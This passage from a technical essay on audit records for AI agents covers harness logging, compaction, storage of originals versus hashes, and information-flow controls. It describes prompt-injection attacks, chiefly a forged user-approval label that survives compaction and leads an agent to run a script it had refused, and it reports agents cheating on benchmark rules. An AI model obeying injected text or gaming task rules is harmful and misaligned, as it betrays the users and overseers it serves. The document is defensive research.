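Given such a log and the right version of the harness, an auditor can repeat the filtering and rebuild what the model read at any step. Even L3M's log is incomplete, though, because L3M adds a few notes to each request to suit the particular model and doesn't store them. As Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge, reproducing a request exactly also requires those notes and the version of the code that formatted it.

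If the sanitizer runs before the harness writes the log entry, as it can in the LivePI defence described earlier, the log won't contain the deleted sentences, even if nobody edits it afterwards.

### An audit record for every transfer

Shah and Kathrotia, two engineers at Google, have worked out in detail what a harness should record as text moves through it. They divide the information an agent uses into four stores:

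- **Working context:** the current prompt, and the KV cache, which holds calculations the model's server has saved for text it has already processed.
- **Session history:** the full transcript of the run, outside the prompt.
- **Environment:** the files, web pages, mailboxes and applications that the agent works on.
- **Persistent memory:** what the agent keeps from one run to the next.

The harness keeps its log and its list of approvals in a separate place, where the agent can't modify them. Information moves between the stores in eight kinds of transfer, and the harness records each transfer.

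| Transfer | What happens | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Retrieved content enters the context | Source, trust and sensitivity labels, content hash, and the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rule files, tool definitions and memories | Their hashes, and why it admitted each memory |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older turns | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full transcript |
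| Memory write | The agent saves something for later runs | Where the content came from, who wrote it, and any check of it |
| Consolidation | The harness merges memories | The sources of each merged entry, and which entries it replaced |
| Action | The agent changes something outside itself | Tool, arguments, the inputs behind the request, and the approval used |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | The snapshots restored, the cache they belong to, and effects that can't be undone |
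| Delegation | The agent hands work to another agent | The task, the permissions passed on, and the result |

Code in the harness writes these records, because a model can be wrong about what it read or why it acted. The harness also ties each tool result to the call that requested it and ignores any claim in the text about where it came from. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line defeated a simpler origin check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged.

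The log holds hashes, and the full text goes into a separate store that the operator encrypts or restricts access to. Each log record points to the relevant text, so someone can check the order of events without reading anyone's email. If text from a session ends up in persistent memory, the operator has to keep that part of the session history for as long as the memory exists, or the pointer to it will break.

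All eight transfers use the same record format, which has six groups of fields. The table shows these fields for two moments in the invoice example, using invented identifiers.

| Fields | The agent reads the email | The agent pays the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| (i) Type, place in the run, time | Observation; session 8812, step 4; 09:14:07; hash of the previous record | Action; session 8812, step 9; 09:14:52; hash of the previous record |
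| (ii) Who acted, for whom, with what authority | Harness, for the accounts department; permission to read the mailbox | Model, for the accounts department; approval 311, used once |
| (iii) Inputs | Email E17: sender's address, hash of the original copy, labels "untrusted" and "confidential" | User's request, invoice and filtered copy E17-F, each with its hash and labels |
| (iv) Outputs and stored text | E17-F: hash, same labels; pointers to the original and filtered copies | Payment confirmation: hash; pointer to the complete model input |
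| (v) Checks and duties | Changed-account rule replaced one sentence (fixed rule); duty opened: phone the supplier | Payee and amount allowed (fixed rule); duty to phone the supplier still open |
| (vi) Snapshots | None needed | Snapshots of the environment, transcript and memory; session and cache identifiers from the model's server |

A compliance auditor can see from field (v) that the company paid while it still had a duty to phone the supplier. The sanitizer rule can create that duty as soon as it matches the sentence about the new account, even if the model never reads that sentence. An investigator can follow the pointer in field (iv) to the original email, check that its hash matches the one in field (iii), and read the account number to the supplier. Field (iii) of the payment record shows that the agent had only the filtered copy when it decided.

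Shah and Kathrotia's list has no separate transfer for a sanitizer, so this example treats sanitizing as part of the observation. Their fields identify the parts of a model input but don't require its exact bytes. An operator who wants to replay the decision has to add a pointer to the complete model input, as the table does, and record the model version and settings.

### Tracing a failure backwards

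Shah and Kathrotia illustrate the use of these records with a failure in five steps:

1. An agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction.
2. The page is so long that it triggers compaction, and the summary omits one of the user's constraints.
3. The agent saves some of the page's content to memory.
4. In a later session, the harness loads that memory and the agent takes a prohibited action.
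5. The harness restores the files to their earlier state, but the model's server keeps its cache from the session.

An auditor starts from the prohibited action and works backwards. The action record lists the inputs behind it, including an entry from memory. The record of that memory write gives the web page as its source, and the observation record labels the page untrusted. The compaction record lists the user's constraints before and after, so the auditor can see which one disappeared. The rollback record shows that the harness restored the files without starting a new cache.

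The last step matters because leftover calculations can affect what a model does next. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which a cache retained from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. In those cases, a perfect copy of the request would not have contained everything that influenced the model.

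The original web page matters here too, because without it the auditor could trace the bad memory to that page but could not determine what instructions the page contained for the agent.

### The test of the audit design

Shah and Kathrotia built a working version of the design and ran it on 240 multi-step trajectories. Half were clean. The other half contained planted faults, with 20 runs for each of six kinds:

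- a hidden instruction with a forged statement of origin
- a constraint lost during compaction
- a merged memory that carried more authority than its source
- an old approval reused after a rollback
- a rollback that left the server's cache in place
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or mishandled untrusted data

They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with ordinary lifecycle spans, which are timed entries for model and tool calls in the widely used OpenTelemetry format.

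| Record | Faulty runs detected | False alarms on clean runs | Failing step located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

With the full design, the auditor's program found the exact failing step in 118 of the 120 faulty runs, compared with 13 using the lifecycle spans and 20 using the tool log. Fixed checks, such as comparing hashes and matching identifiers, found most of these steps. The only faults those checks missed were constraints lost through paraphrasing, and a model-based check caught most of them.

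The researchers then removed groups of fields to see which ones mattered. Without segment lineage, the fields that link each piece of text to the pieces it came from, the program located the failing step in only 48.3% of faulty runs. The figure was 65.0% without the approval and cache fields, and 83.3% without the comparison of text before and after a rewrite.

These results are a little too tidy, because the three removals eliminated correct answers in 60, 40 and 18 runs, which add up to exactly 118. The simplest explanation is that locating each planted fault took only one group of fields. That makes sense for a test with separate kinds of fault, but an auditor would need all three groups at once to trace a failure like the five-step chain. Shah and Kathrotia note that nobody has yet tested such chains from end to end.

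They also built both the faults and the system that looks for them, so the test mainly shows that the fields work as designed. It doesn't show how often such faults occur in real companies, or how well the system would handle faults its designers hadn't thought of. None of the six kinds involves a sanitizer deleting a true statement, as in the invoice example. The closest is the constraint lost in compaction. The gap between 10.8% and 98.3% is still large enough that I would expect some of it to remain in a fairer test, because the ordinary logs don't contain the links between one text and the next.

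### What the storage costs

Writing the records takes very little time or space. In 20,000 timed transfers, the median delay was 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of transfer, and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. Records averaged 524 bytes. Chawla and Koul report similar figures for Chronicle: 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per boundary. In their test of a small model on a laptop, each call took about three seconds, and they couldn't detect any slowdown from recording. Checks that need a model take much longer, since each one adds a model call.

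The full text takes more storage than the records. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run of either of two long benchmarks produces several hundred thousand tokens on average. Suppose a company completes 1,000 such tasks a day, and each task involves 1,000 transfers, 500,000 tokens of text at about four bytes per token, and 300 model calls with an average input of 100,000 tokens.

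| What the company stores | Per task | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Audit records | 0.5 MB | 0.2 TB |
| Original text | 2 MB | 0.7 TB |
| Filtered copies, if filters changed every piece | 2 MB | 0.7 TB |
| Complete model inputs, each saved in full | 120 MB | 44 TB |
| Screenshots, if the agent takes 1,000 of 0.5 MB each | 500 MB | 183 TB |

The records and both versions of the text come to about 1.65 terabytes a year. If storage costs two US cents per gigabyte per month, the company would pay about $33 a month by the end of the year. The estimate of the amount of text is somewhat high, because the model itself writes part of the 500,000 tokens, and that part needs no second copy since it doesn't come from an outside source.

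Saving every model input in full takes far more storage, mostly because each input repeats nearly all of the one before it. A better method is to store each piece of text once, under its content hash, and keep an ordered list of hashes for each call. tianpan.co recommends this for prompts and tool results. This method would reduce storage from 120 megabytes per task to a few, and an investigator could still rebuild every input exactly.

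Screenshots are the main storage problem. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand transfers with full screenshots take up hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. A harness can often run a command again to recover its text output, but it can't recapture a screen that has since changed. A hash can't replace the image either, because an auditor needs to see what was on the screen. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping only the relevant parts of the screen, storing the changes between successive images, or removing visible personal data before archiving.

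The original text may also be impossible to fetch again. The supplier's email may stay on the mail server for years, but a web page, a price or a database entry can change within minutes of the agent reading it. An operator who plans to go back to the source should check that the original text will still be available.

### Who benefits from the stored text

Stored originals might also help the agent, since it could look up whatever a summary left out. Salle and colleagues tested this on long tasks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small models. Just before each compaction, the harness saved the entire history to a file, and the summary included the file's location.

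This brought no consistent improvement over ordinary summaries. On the research papers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same with the file as without it, while GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. I would give that drop little weight, because each configuration was run only twice on each of three papers. Salle and colleagues suggest that the agents could already recover most of what they needed from their own working files. An agent whose instructions exist only in the conversation might benefit more.

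The summaries left out instructions that an auditor would want to see. The instructions for rebuilding a program included three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of users' constraints, compared with 17% in the ConPACT tests. But they lost 36% of the instructions about how to work, compared with 6% of the requirements for what to build.

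Keeping the originals therefore seems to benefit mainly reviewers. An operator who looks only at task results will see a small cost and no benefit, and probably won't keep the originals unless a customer, insurer or regulator asks.

In the same study, the full histories showed that some agents had begun cheating before the first compaction, when the rules against it were still in the model input. A reviewer who had only the summaries, which had dropped those rules, might have blamed compaction for the cheating.

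## The case for storing as little content as possible

An operator who saves every original ends up storing the passwords, account numbers, details about other people, and attackers' instructions that the filters remove. People who favour storing as little content as possible think this defeats much of the purpose of filtering. They would record what the agent did but not keep the text it read.

They can also point out that the supplier's email is already in the company's mailbox, which has its own passwords, access rules and deletion schedule. A second copy in the agent's archive gives a thief another place to find the email, and staff who delete it from the mailbox may not know that the archive still has a copy.

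### How stored traces cause harm

In November 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool with built-in agents, explained how an attacker had used a store of old traces to get into its internal systems (summarised in Foma, 2026). Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, and the key leaked from there. The attacker used it to copy traces of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, that the two companies shared. A few of the traces, from less than 0.01% of customers, still contained working credentials. The attacker used these to reach other online services, then Cursor's internal systems, and finally planted a malicious copy of a popular extension where Cursor's users download extensions. Up to 5,000 users could have received it in about eleven hours.

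A few weeks earlier Warp, another maker of programming tools, had disclosed a breach of agent logs through one of its suppliers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Warp Vendor Attack Exposed AI Agent Logs and Telemetry* (2026), Warp's chief executive estimated that the breach may have affected about 1% of users, or at least 8,000 people. The company did not say whether the logs included prompts, source code or credentials.

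Redaction reduces this risk, but even a very good redactor misses something in a large archive. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks a day and its redactor misses a working password in one task out of 10,000. After a year the archive holds about 36 working passwords, any one of which may be enough for a thief.

Cursor had permission to train models on its traces and had deliberately shared them, so the breach is weaker evidence against an encrypted audit store that few people can open. But forensic tools can also copy secrets into the evidence they collect. Foma planted a fake access token in a test installation of an agent program called Hermes and ran a forensic script, which copied the token verbatim into its evidence file. Foma concludes that software should remove secrets before it writes a record. Scanning the store later, as Cursor now does, finds a credential only after it has been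 exposed to theft.

A lawsuit can also expose an archive. If the company and the supplier go to court over the payment, the supplier's lawyers may demand the agent's logs, which may contain emails from customers unconnected to the dispute. If the company never kept that text, it can't hand it over, but it also loses the option of using it in its own defence.

Agents can also read the archive. Several of the harnesses described earlier let an agent fetch original text that a summary or receipt left out. If the sanitizer removed a hostile instruction and the agent later fetches the original, the agent will see the instruction and may follow it. The harness has to run the sanitizer again on every fetch, or keep the originals where no working agent can reach them. An investigator who asks an AI model to search the archive for attacks runs the same risk, since the model will read them too.

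### What logging tools keep by default

Commercial logging practice leans towards this view, though not consistently. The OpenTelemetry project publishes shared formats that let one company's program send monitoring records to another company's tools. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which cover calls to language models, software should not record instructions, user messages or model outputs by default. It records details such as the model's name, the number of tokens, the timing and any error. A developer has to opt in to record the arguments and results of tool calls.

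With the default settings, a log of the invoice task could show that the agent searched a mailbox and then called a payment tool. It would not include the email, the amount or the account.

OpenTelemetry gives developers two other options. They can put the content directly in the log, which it considers best suited to settings such as testing, where the volume is manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or are met by the storage. Or they can put the content in a separate store and keep only references in the log. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the operator can then control access to the log and the content separately. This is close to what Shah and Kathrotia propose, so an operator can follow the conventions and still keep everything. However, the April 2026 text has only a "TODO" where it should explain how to record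 the references, so each developer has to invent a way to link a log entry to its content.

Turning on content capture doesn't guarantee a copy of what the model read, either. Developers may filter or truncate the messages. They may also install a "hook", their own code that can change the content before the software records it, and OpenTelemetry recommends recording the changed version. Under the conventions, the record of a retrieved document should include at least an identifier and a relevance score, but need not include the text. An auditor could see that the agent retrieved document 456 with a score of 0.87, but not what the document contained.

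These conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Content capture was still opt-in, as it already is in some products. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, users of the coding assistant VS Code Copilot must turn on one setting to export records and another to include prompts and tool results.

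Grafana, which sells monitoring software, has different defaults for different products. Grafana's *Data handling and privacy* explains that its ready-made integrations for coding agents send only metadata, while conversations and tool results stay on the user's computer. But its general software kit, which developers use to monitor their own agents, captures system prompts and messages as they are, and Grafana suggests that developers filter out sensitive data before sending it. Recording the complete request to the model provider, which an investigator would need for replay, is off by default. Grafana keeps conversations for 30 days unless the customer arranges otherwise, so if a supplier complains after two months, the conversation may already be gone.

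Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends filtering the audit log itself. In *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information*, AWS warns that if a company filters only the agent's replies to users, data can still leak through other routes, including messages between agents, memory and logs. It advises sending all of these through one filter that masks most personal data and blocks passwords and private keys. The filter also covers financial account numbers.

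Masking content only on its way to the log can make the log misleading. Suppose the agent reads a supplier's new account number in full, but the log shows a placeholder. An auditor may conclude that the model never received the number. AWS advises logging every filtering decision, with the type of data, the action taken and the destination. An entry that names the audit log as the destination would prevent this mistake, provided the auditor knows to look for it.

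Amazon's memory service filters personal data out of its long-term memory by default, but its short-term memory keeps the original content. AWS tells customers who aren't allowed to store personal data in any form to filter it before it reaches short-term memory. Other customers may therefore be keeping the originals without realising it. The originals are useful to an investigator, but keeping them breaks any promise that the company doesn't.

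### A log that stores hashes

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) describes what a log with almost no content could look like. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF lists the first version as an individual draft and has not adopted the proposal as a standard. The second version, numbered 01, dates from August 2026 and expires in February 2027.

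Each entry in the log records the time, the agent, the type of action, the outcome and, as in Shah and Kathrotia's design, a hash of the previous entry. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in these entries. The harness records hashes of them instead, along with hashes of the details sent to each tool, the tool's response and the model's reasoning. An optional "content fingerprint" is a hash of an action's full content, computed before any redaction. Operators who need the raw data for debugging must store it in a separate system with its own access controls.

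When someone exercises a legal right to have their data erased, the operator replaces the entry with a "tombstone", which records that an entry existed and why the operator deleted it. The tombstone should keep the content fingerprint, if there was one, so that anyone who later produces the deleted text can show that it matches.

Sharif's example is a payment agent that sends £500. Six entries cover just over a second:

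1. The session starts.
2. The agent asks a screening service whether the payment would break sanctions.
3. The service answers "clear", and the log records which version of the sanctions list it used.
4. The log records a decision to approve the payment, with the policy applied, the model's name and a confidence of 0.97.
5. The agent makes the payment.
6. The session closes.

A reader can see the amount and the policy but not who received the money, because the payee appears only inside a hash. The sanctions check contains no more personal data but is far more informative. It gives the result and the version of the list, so an auditor who learns the payee's name from the bank can repeat the check. The best minimal log would have many fields like this. For the supplier's email, it could record that the message claimed a change of account, that a rule removed the claim, and whether anyone phoned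 the supplier. A compliance auditor could do a lot with those three facts without reading the email.

But somebody has to choose the fields in advance, and a log designed around changed bank accounts will probably not have a field for a different kind of fraud. An investigator with the original text can ask questions that nobody thought of when the agent ran.

### What a matching hash proves

Sharif uses SHA-256 hashes. A matching hash is very strong evidence that an email found in the mailbox is the one the agent received, because nobody knows how to write a different email with the same hash.

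A mismatch is harder to interpret. Someone may have altered the email, but a mismatch can also occur because a mail server added a line to the header or a program saved the text with different line endings. The operator can reduce false alarms by hashing the body separately from the header and recording exactly what went into each hash.

A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long whether the original was a short email or a thousand-page report, so the text can't be recovered from the hash if nobody has a copy. This may not matter much for emails, since the sender and the recipient usually both have one. It is a bigger problem for web pages and tool outputs that can change within minutes. Many pages also include an advertisement or the current time, which changes the hash on every visit. A service may have no record of the answer it gave the agent.

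A record that stores only a digest (hash) of the content therefore depends on another system to keep the original. It works best when the original is in a well-run company system, such as a mailbox or document archive, and worst for live data from outside the company.

### Guessing the text behind a hash

Sharif writes that nobody can reverse the content fingerprint to recover the original data. This is true in practice for long, unpredictable text, but an attacker can recover a short value by hashing every possibility and checking which one matches. A nine-digit account number has only a billion possibilities. At ten million hashes a second, a modest speed for a computer, trying them all takes 100 seconds.

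The sample log in the draft happens to illustrate the problem. The hash of the payment details begins d4735e3a265e16ee, as does the SHA-256 hash of "2". The hash given for the model's reasoning begins like the hash of "1". These inputs are stand-ins for real data, so they reveal nothing private, but anyone could recover them by trying a few short strings.

The other text in payment details or an email makes a hashed account number harder to guess only if the attacker can't supply that text. Suppose an operator keeps a redacted email, with "[ACCOUNT]" in place of the number, and a plain hash of the original. Each record may seem harmless alone, but an attacker with both can recover the number by putting each possible number in place of the label, hashing the whole email and comparing the result with the stored hash. Each guess takes longer than hashing the number alone, but a single computer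 can still easily try them all.

An honest investigator could use the same trick to recover the number. It fails when the filter has removed a whole sentence, as in the invoice example, because the investigator would have to guess the wording too. English text has very roughly one bit of unpredictability per character, so a sentence of 100 characters has about 2¹⁰⁰ plausible versions. Trying them all would take trillions of years, even at ten billion guesses a second. If the sentence followed a supplier's standard wording, the search could be much shorter, since only the number would be unknown.

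Adding a random value to the text before hashing, which programmers call a salt, doesn't solve the problem if the log stores that value beside the hash. The attacker simply includes it in every guess. A keyed hash does solve it, because the computation also needs a secret:

plain hash = SHA-256(text)

keyed hash = HMAC-SHA-256(key, text)

HMAC is a standard way of combining a key with a hash function. If the key is random and 256 bits long, an attacker who doesn't have it can't test guesses about the hashed text, even if that text is only a nine-digit number. The draft specifies plain SHA-256 for its content hashes, without a key or salt. Sharif recognises that an entry may contain personal data "even in hashed form", and tells operators to find such entries when someone asks for erasure. But under the draft, the tombstone that replaces an erased entry should keep the fingerprint, so somebody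 who can guess the erased text can still confirm it.

Keyed hashes also have drawbacks. The supplier can't check an email against the log without help, because only someone with the key can compute the hash. If the company loses the key, nobody can check anything against the log. Anyone who has the key can still work out a hashed account number by trying all billion possibilities. The operator should therefore keep the key away from people who can read the log, perhaps by giving it to an outside auditor.

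### Identifying an author without a log

Sometimes even the hashes are gone and only an agent's report remains. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this situation called Implicit Execution Tracing, which identifies which agent wrote each part of a text produced by several agents.

Each agent has a secret key. Before the model chooses a token, the program uses the key and the preceding text to shuffle the vocabulary, raises or lowers the scores of the possible tokens slightly in a pattern specific to that agent, and then undoes the shuffle. The changes are too small for a reader to notice. An auditor with all the keys can later repeat the shuffle and give each token *j* a score *x*ⱼ(*a*) for each agent *a*, which tends to be higher if that agent wrote it. A single token provides very little evidence, so the method averages the scores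 over a window of *w* tokens, normally 64:

*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) Σ *x*ⱼ(*a*), for *j* from *t* to *t* + *w* − 1

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch, and a shift in the averages suggests another agent has taken over.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the correct agent. Two existing watermarking methods that Nian and colleagues adapted to the task attributed 74% to 84% correctly. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the text but no keys, attributed less than a third correctly. The hidden signal had no significant effect on the agents' scores in arithmetic and school mathematics.

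Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders after the agents had written the text made almost no difference in most tests. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered the score by about five percentage points, even though the researchers supplied the correct boundaries between agents in that test.

Knowing the authors helps less in explaining failures. In one benchmark, researchers removed the agents' names from records of failed tasks and asked a model which agent was responsible. The model was right at most 4% of the time without the signal and 22% to 24% of the time with it. With the names in place, it was right 33% to 54% of the time, depending on how the researchers asked the question.

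The method also requires cooperation before anything goes wrong, because every agent has to add the signal as it writes and the auditor has to hold the keys. An operator who rents a model from another company usually can't alter its token scores to add the signal. Nian and colleagues did not test the method against people who try to remove or forge the signal.

For the invoice, the method could show that the payment agent wrote the sentence "I paid the account on file." It can't recover anything from the supplier's email, because the agent only read that email.

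### The invoice with only hashes

Suppose the harness in the invoice example keeps no text. It records times, tool names, the rule that changed the email, and keyed hashes of the original copy, the filtered copy and the payment details. The last column assumes that the company also finds the email in its mailbox and that the hash matches.

| Question | Digest-only record | Record and matching email |
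|---|---|---|
| When did the agent read the email and pay? | Answered | Answered |
| Did the filter change the email, and why? | Yes: the two hashes differ, and the log names the changed-account rule | Answered, with the missing sentence |
| Did anyone phone the supplier first? | Answered only if staff log such calls | The same |
| Which account did the company pay? | Not answered, but the bank knows, and the hash can confirm the details | The same |
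| Which account did the email give? | Not answered | Answered |
| Was the notice genuine? | Not answered | The company can read the number to the supplier and ask |
| Was the agent right that the email gave no other account? | Probably not, since the changed-account rule fired | No |
| Would the agent have acted differently with the full email? | Not answered | Replay can test this if the operator can rebuild the rest of the model input |

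The compliance auditor loses little here, but the fraud investigator loses a lot if the email is gone. That may well happen in this type of fraud, because criminals who have taken over the company's own email account can delete the message after the agent has read it. The log would then prove that an email arrived and that a rule removed a claim about a bank account, but the police would have no account number to trace.

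## The case for marking untrusted text instead of deleting it

A hostile sentence in an email, such as a request to pay a new bank account, does no harm until an agent acts on it. People who favour marking therefore want the harness to keep the whole email, record where it came from and how far to trust it, and check that record before carrying out any serious action. If this works, the operator can protect the agent without destroying evidence, and an investigator can still read the hostile sentence in the original email.

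For this to work, the mark has to be somewhere an attacker can't write.

### Keeping the speaker in a separate field

Most model services accept a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has text and a separate field, usually called the role, which identifies the source as the developer, the user, the model or a tool. An email that the agent fetches arrives as a tool message, and whoever wrote it controls the text but not the role.

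During compaction, some harnesses join the whole conversation into one string and replace each message's role with a short text label showing who was speaking. If they don't alter similar labels inside retrieved content, an outsider can write text that looks like a message from the user in that string.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested nine open-source coding harnesses for this flaw. In each test, the agent had read material containing a forged message in which the user seemed to approve a command in advance. Each harness's own formatting code and compaction prompt were then used to produce summaries, in five runs on each of three models.

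| How the harness passes the conversation to the summarizer | Harness | Summaries that recorded the forgery as the user's approval |
|---|---|---|
| One string with text labels | pi, opencode, Aider | 15 of 15 each (100%) |
| One string with text labels | OpenHands | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| One string with text labels | Cline | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Separate messages with role fields | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each (0%) |

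A harness with no failures in 15 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 18%, at the 95% confidence level. The four harnesses together had no failures in 60 runs, which lowers the limit to about 5%. The gap between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

The harnesses with role fields often kept the forged words in their summaries but attributed them to a document. In a separate test of pi, a harness without role fields, the share of summaries that recorded an approval fell from 87% to 6% when the forged label was removed and the words stayed the same.

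For an auditor, a false approval is worse than a missing sentence, because an auditor checking whether the user authorised an action will find the approval and may look no further. In one live session with pi, the agent inspected an attacker's setup script and refused to run it. The summary kept the agent's security concerns but falsely added that the user had now approved the script, and the agent ran it. Dabirsiaghi could trace the approval to a web page because pi's session log still had the original messages.

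In three of the six sessions with the forged line, the agent refused to run the script before compaction and ran it afterwards. This never happened in the matching sessions without the line, although in one of those the agent ran the script at the start, before any compaction.

The simplest repair is to alter, or "escape", anything in retrieved content that resembles a role label before joining the messages. Dabirsiaghi expects this to reduce the rate to about that of unlabelled text. A harness can also check the finished summary, since it still has the user's real messages. Dabirsiaghi built a check that looks at each statement the summary attributes to the user. If the statement resembles untrusted text more closely than it resembles anything the user wrote, the harness relabels it as unattributed instead of deleting it.

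This check caught 77% of the forged approvals and relabelled 2% of legitimate statements. A stricter version that required an exact match with the user's words relabelled at least 72% of legitimate statements, because good summaries paraphrase. Telling the summarizer to ignore injected instructions stopped only 13% to 25% of the forgeries. The check would probably catch less than 77% of forgeries from a determined attacker, who could imitate the user's wording. The legitimate statements came from only four sessions.

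### Labels that follow the text

A role field distinguishes user messages from tool output, but it doesn't distinguish one tool result from another. The supplier's email and the company's supplier register both reach the agent as tool output, but the agent should use only the register to decide where to send money. Information-flow control, a security technique from the 1970s, uses more detailed labels than a role field.

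Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks data as untrusted if an outsider could have written it, and as trusted otherwise. The confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. When the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the harness combines their labels:

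label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

The symbol ⊔ means taking the more restrictive value of each label. Anything based partly on untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the result. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him sales figures that Marco isn't allowed to see yet, and Marco has also written to him. A reply based on both emails has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking Alex.

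Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy for that tool. Costa and colleagues use two main policies. The harness allows a serious action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. It allows an outgoing message only if every recipient may read the data in it. *SPA* (2026) explains that a policy can also require a particular detail of a call to come from a trusted source. For example, a company could require every account number to come from its supplier register.

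These checks don't involve the model, so even if a hostile email causes the model to request a transfer, the harness will still block the transfer.

### Text that an agent can use without reading

With labels alone, reading one untrusted email would block every later payment in the same run. FIDES avoids this by having the harness store untrusted text in a variable and give the model that plans the task only the variable's name. The model can use that name in a tool call, for instance to forward an email it hasn't read, and the harness fills in the text.

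When the planning model needs information from the text, it can send a question to a second, "quarantined" model, which reads the text but has no tools. The answer goes into another untrusted variable. The planning model can also limit the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of choices, and read the result directly. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and a choice among four carries two, so neither has room for a hidden instruction. If that isn't enough, the planning model can open the variable and read the full text, but the harness then treats all its later actions as influenced by untrusted text.

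CaMeL, a slightly earlier design by Debenedetti and colleagues, is stricter. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model plans the task, and an interpreter carries out the plan and calls the tools. A quarantined model extracts values from retrieved text, and the interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Hostile text can change a value but can't send instructions back to the planner. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a CaMeL plan can't depend on anything the tools return, whereas a FIDES agent can read what they return and accept the restrictions that follow.

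These designs suit an investigator because the variable contains the original text. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) calls sanitizing "lossy" and recommends FIDES to companies that need an audit trail. According to Microsoft's documentation, the framework by default hides untrusted tool results in a variable store and logs every call that it blocks or passes to a person. If the policy allowed the payment in the invoice example, that log would not include it. The operator therefore also needs the fuller audit record described earlier, and must make sure the variable store outlasts the run.

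A harness can treat old text similarly, replacing an old tool result with a placeholder and reloading the original if the agent needs it again. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on software repairs in which this solved as many problems as summarizing did, at lower cost. They infer that users' constraints are lost because text is rewritten, not because it is shortened. A placeholder can't distort the original, since the reader sees either the exact text or an obvious gap. When the harness reloads the text, it must also restore the label, or an untrusted page will look like any other.

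### Whether the model obeys marked text anyway

Marking leaves hostile text available to the agent, which may follow it despite the mark. When Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent carried out 152 attacks. Hiding untrusted text in variables, without policy checks, reduced the number to 21. Those attacks still succeeded because the planning model could open a variable and follow the text inside. Adding policy checks reduced the number to zero.

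That zero excludes three attempts that AgentDojo scored as successes against the full system, which the researchers discounted after inspection. They discount attempts when, for example, the policy permitted the action or the attack only altered some text. The result therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though hostile text may still have had some effect.

The checks control an agent's actions much better than its words. A hostile email can still make a quarantined model return an empty summary, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. *CapLite* (2026) gives a test case in which a travel review contains only an instruction to include a certain sentence in the agent's final answer. The agent takes no forbidden action, so an action policy has nothing to block. This limitation matters a lot for an agent that writes briefings, though little for one that pays invoices.

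The checks also make agents less useful, especially in work like the invoice example. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks. Adding labels and policy checks cut this to 37.5%, and hidden variables raised it to 52.5%. In many of the failed tasks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to block.

Kolluri and colleagues recovered some of the loss with PRUDENTIA, a more recent version of FIDES in which the planning model is given the policies and tries to plan around them. They point out that many companies already require a person to approve every serious action, so a fair comparison should count approvals. The table gives their results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

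| Agent | Tasks completed without any human approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, with approval for every serious action | 24.3% | 48 |
| Labels and policy checks | 35.5% | 32 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 19 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

Labels have almost no downside when the task doesn't depend on the untrusted text. On WASP, a set of web tasks such as posting a comment, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack and needed no approvals. It also completed at least as many tasks as an ordinary agent, which attackers diverted in 15% to 61% of cases.

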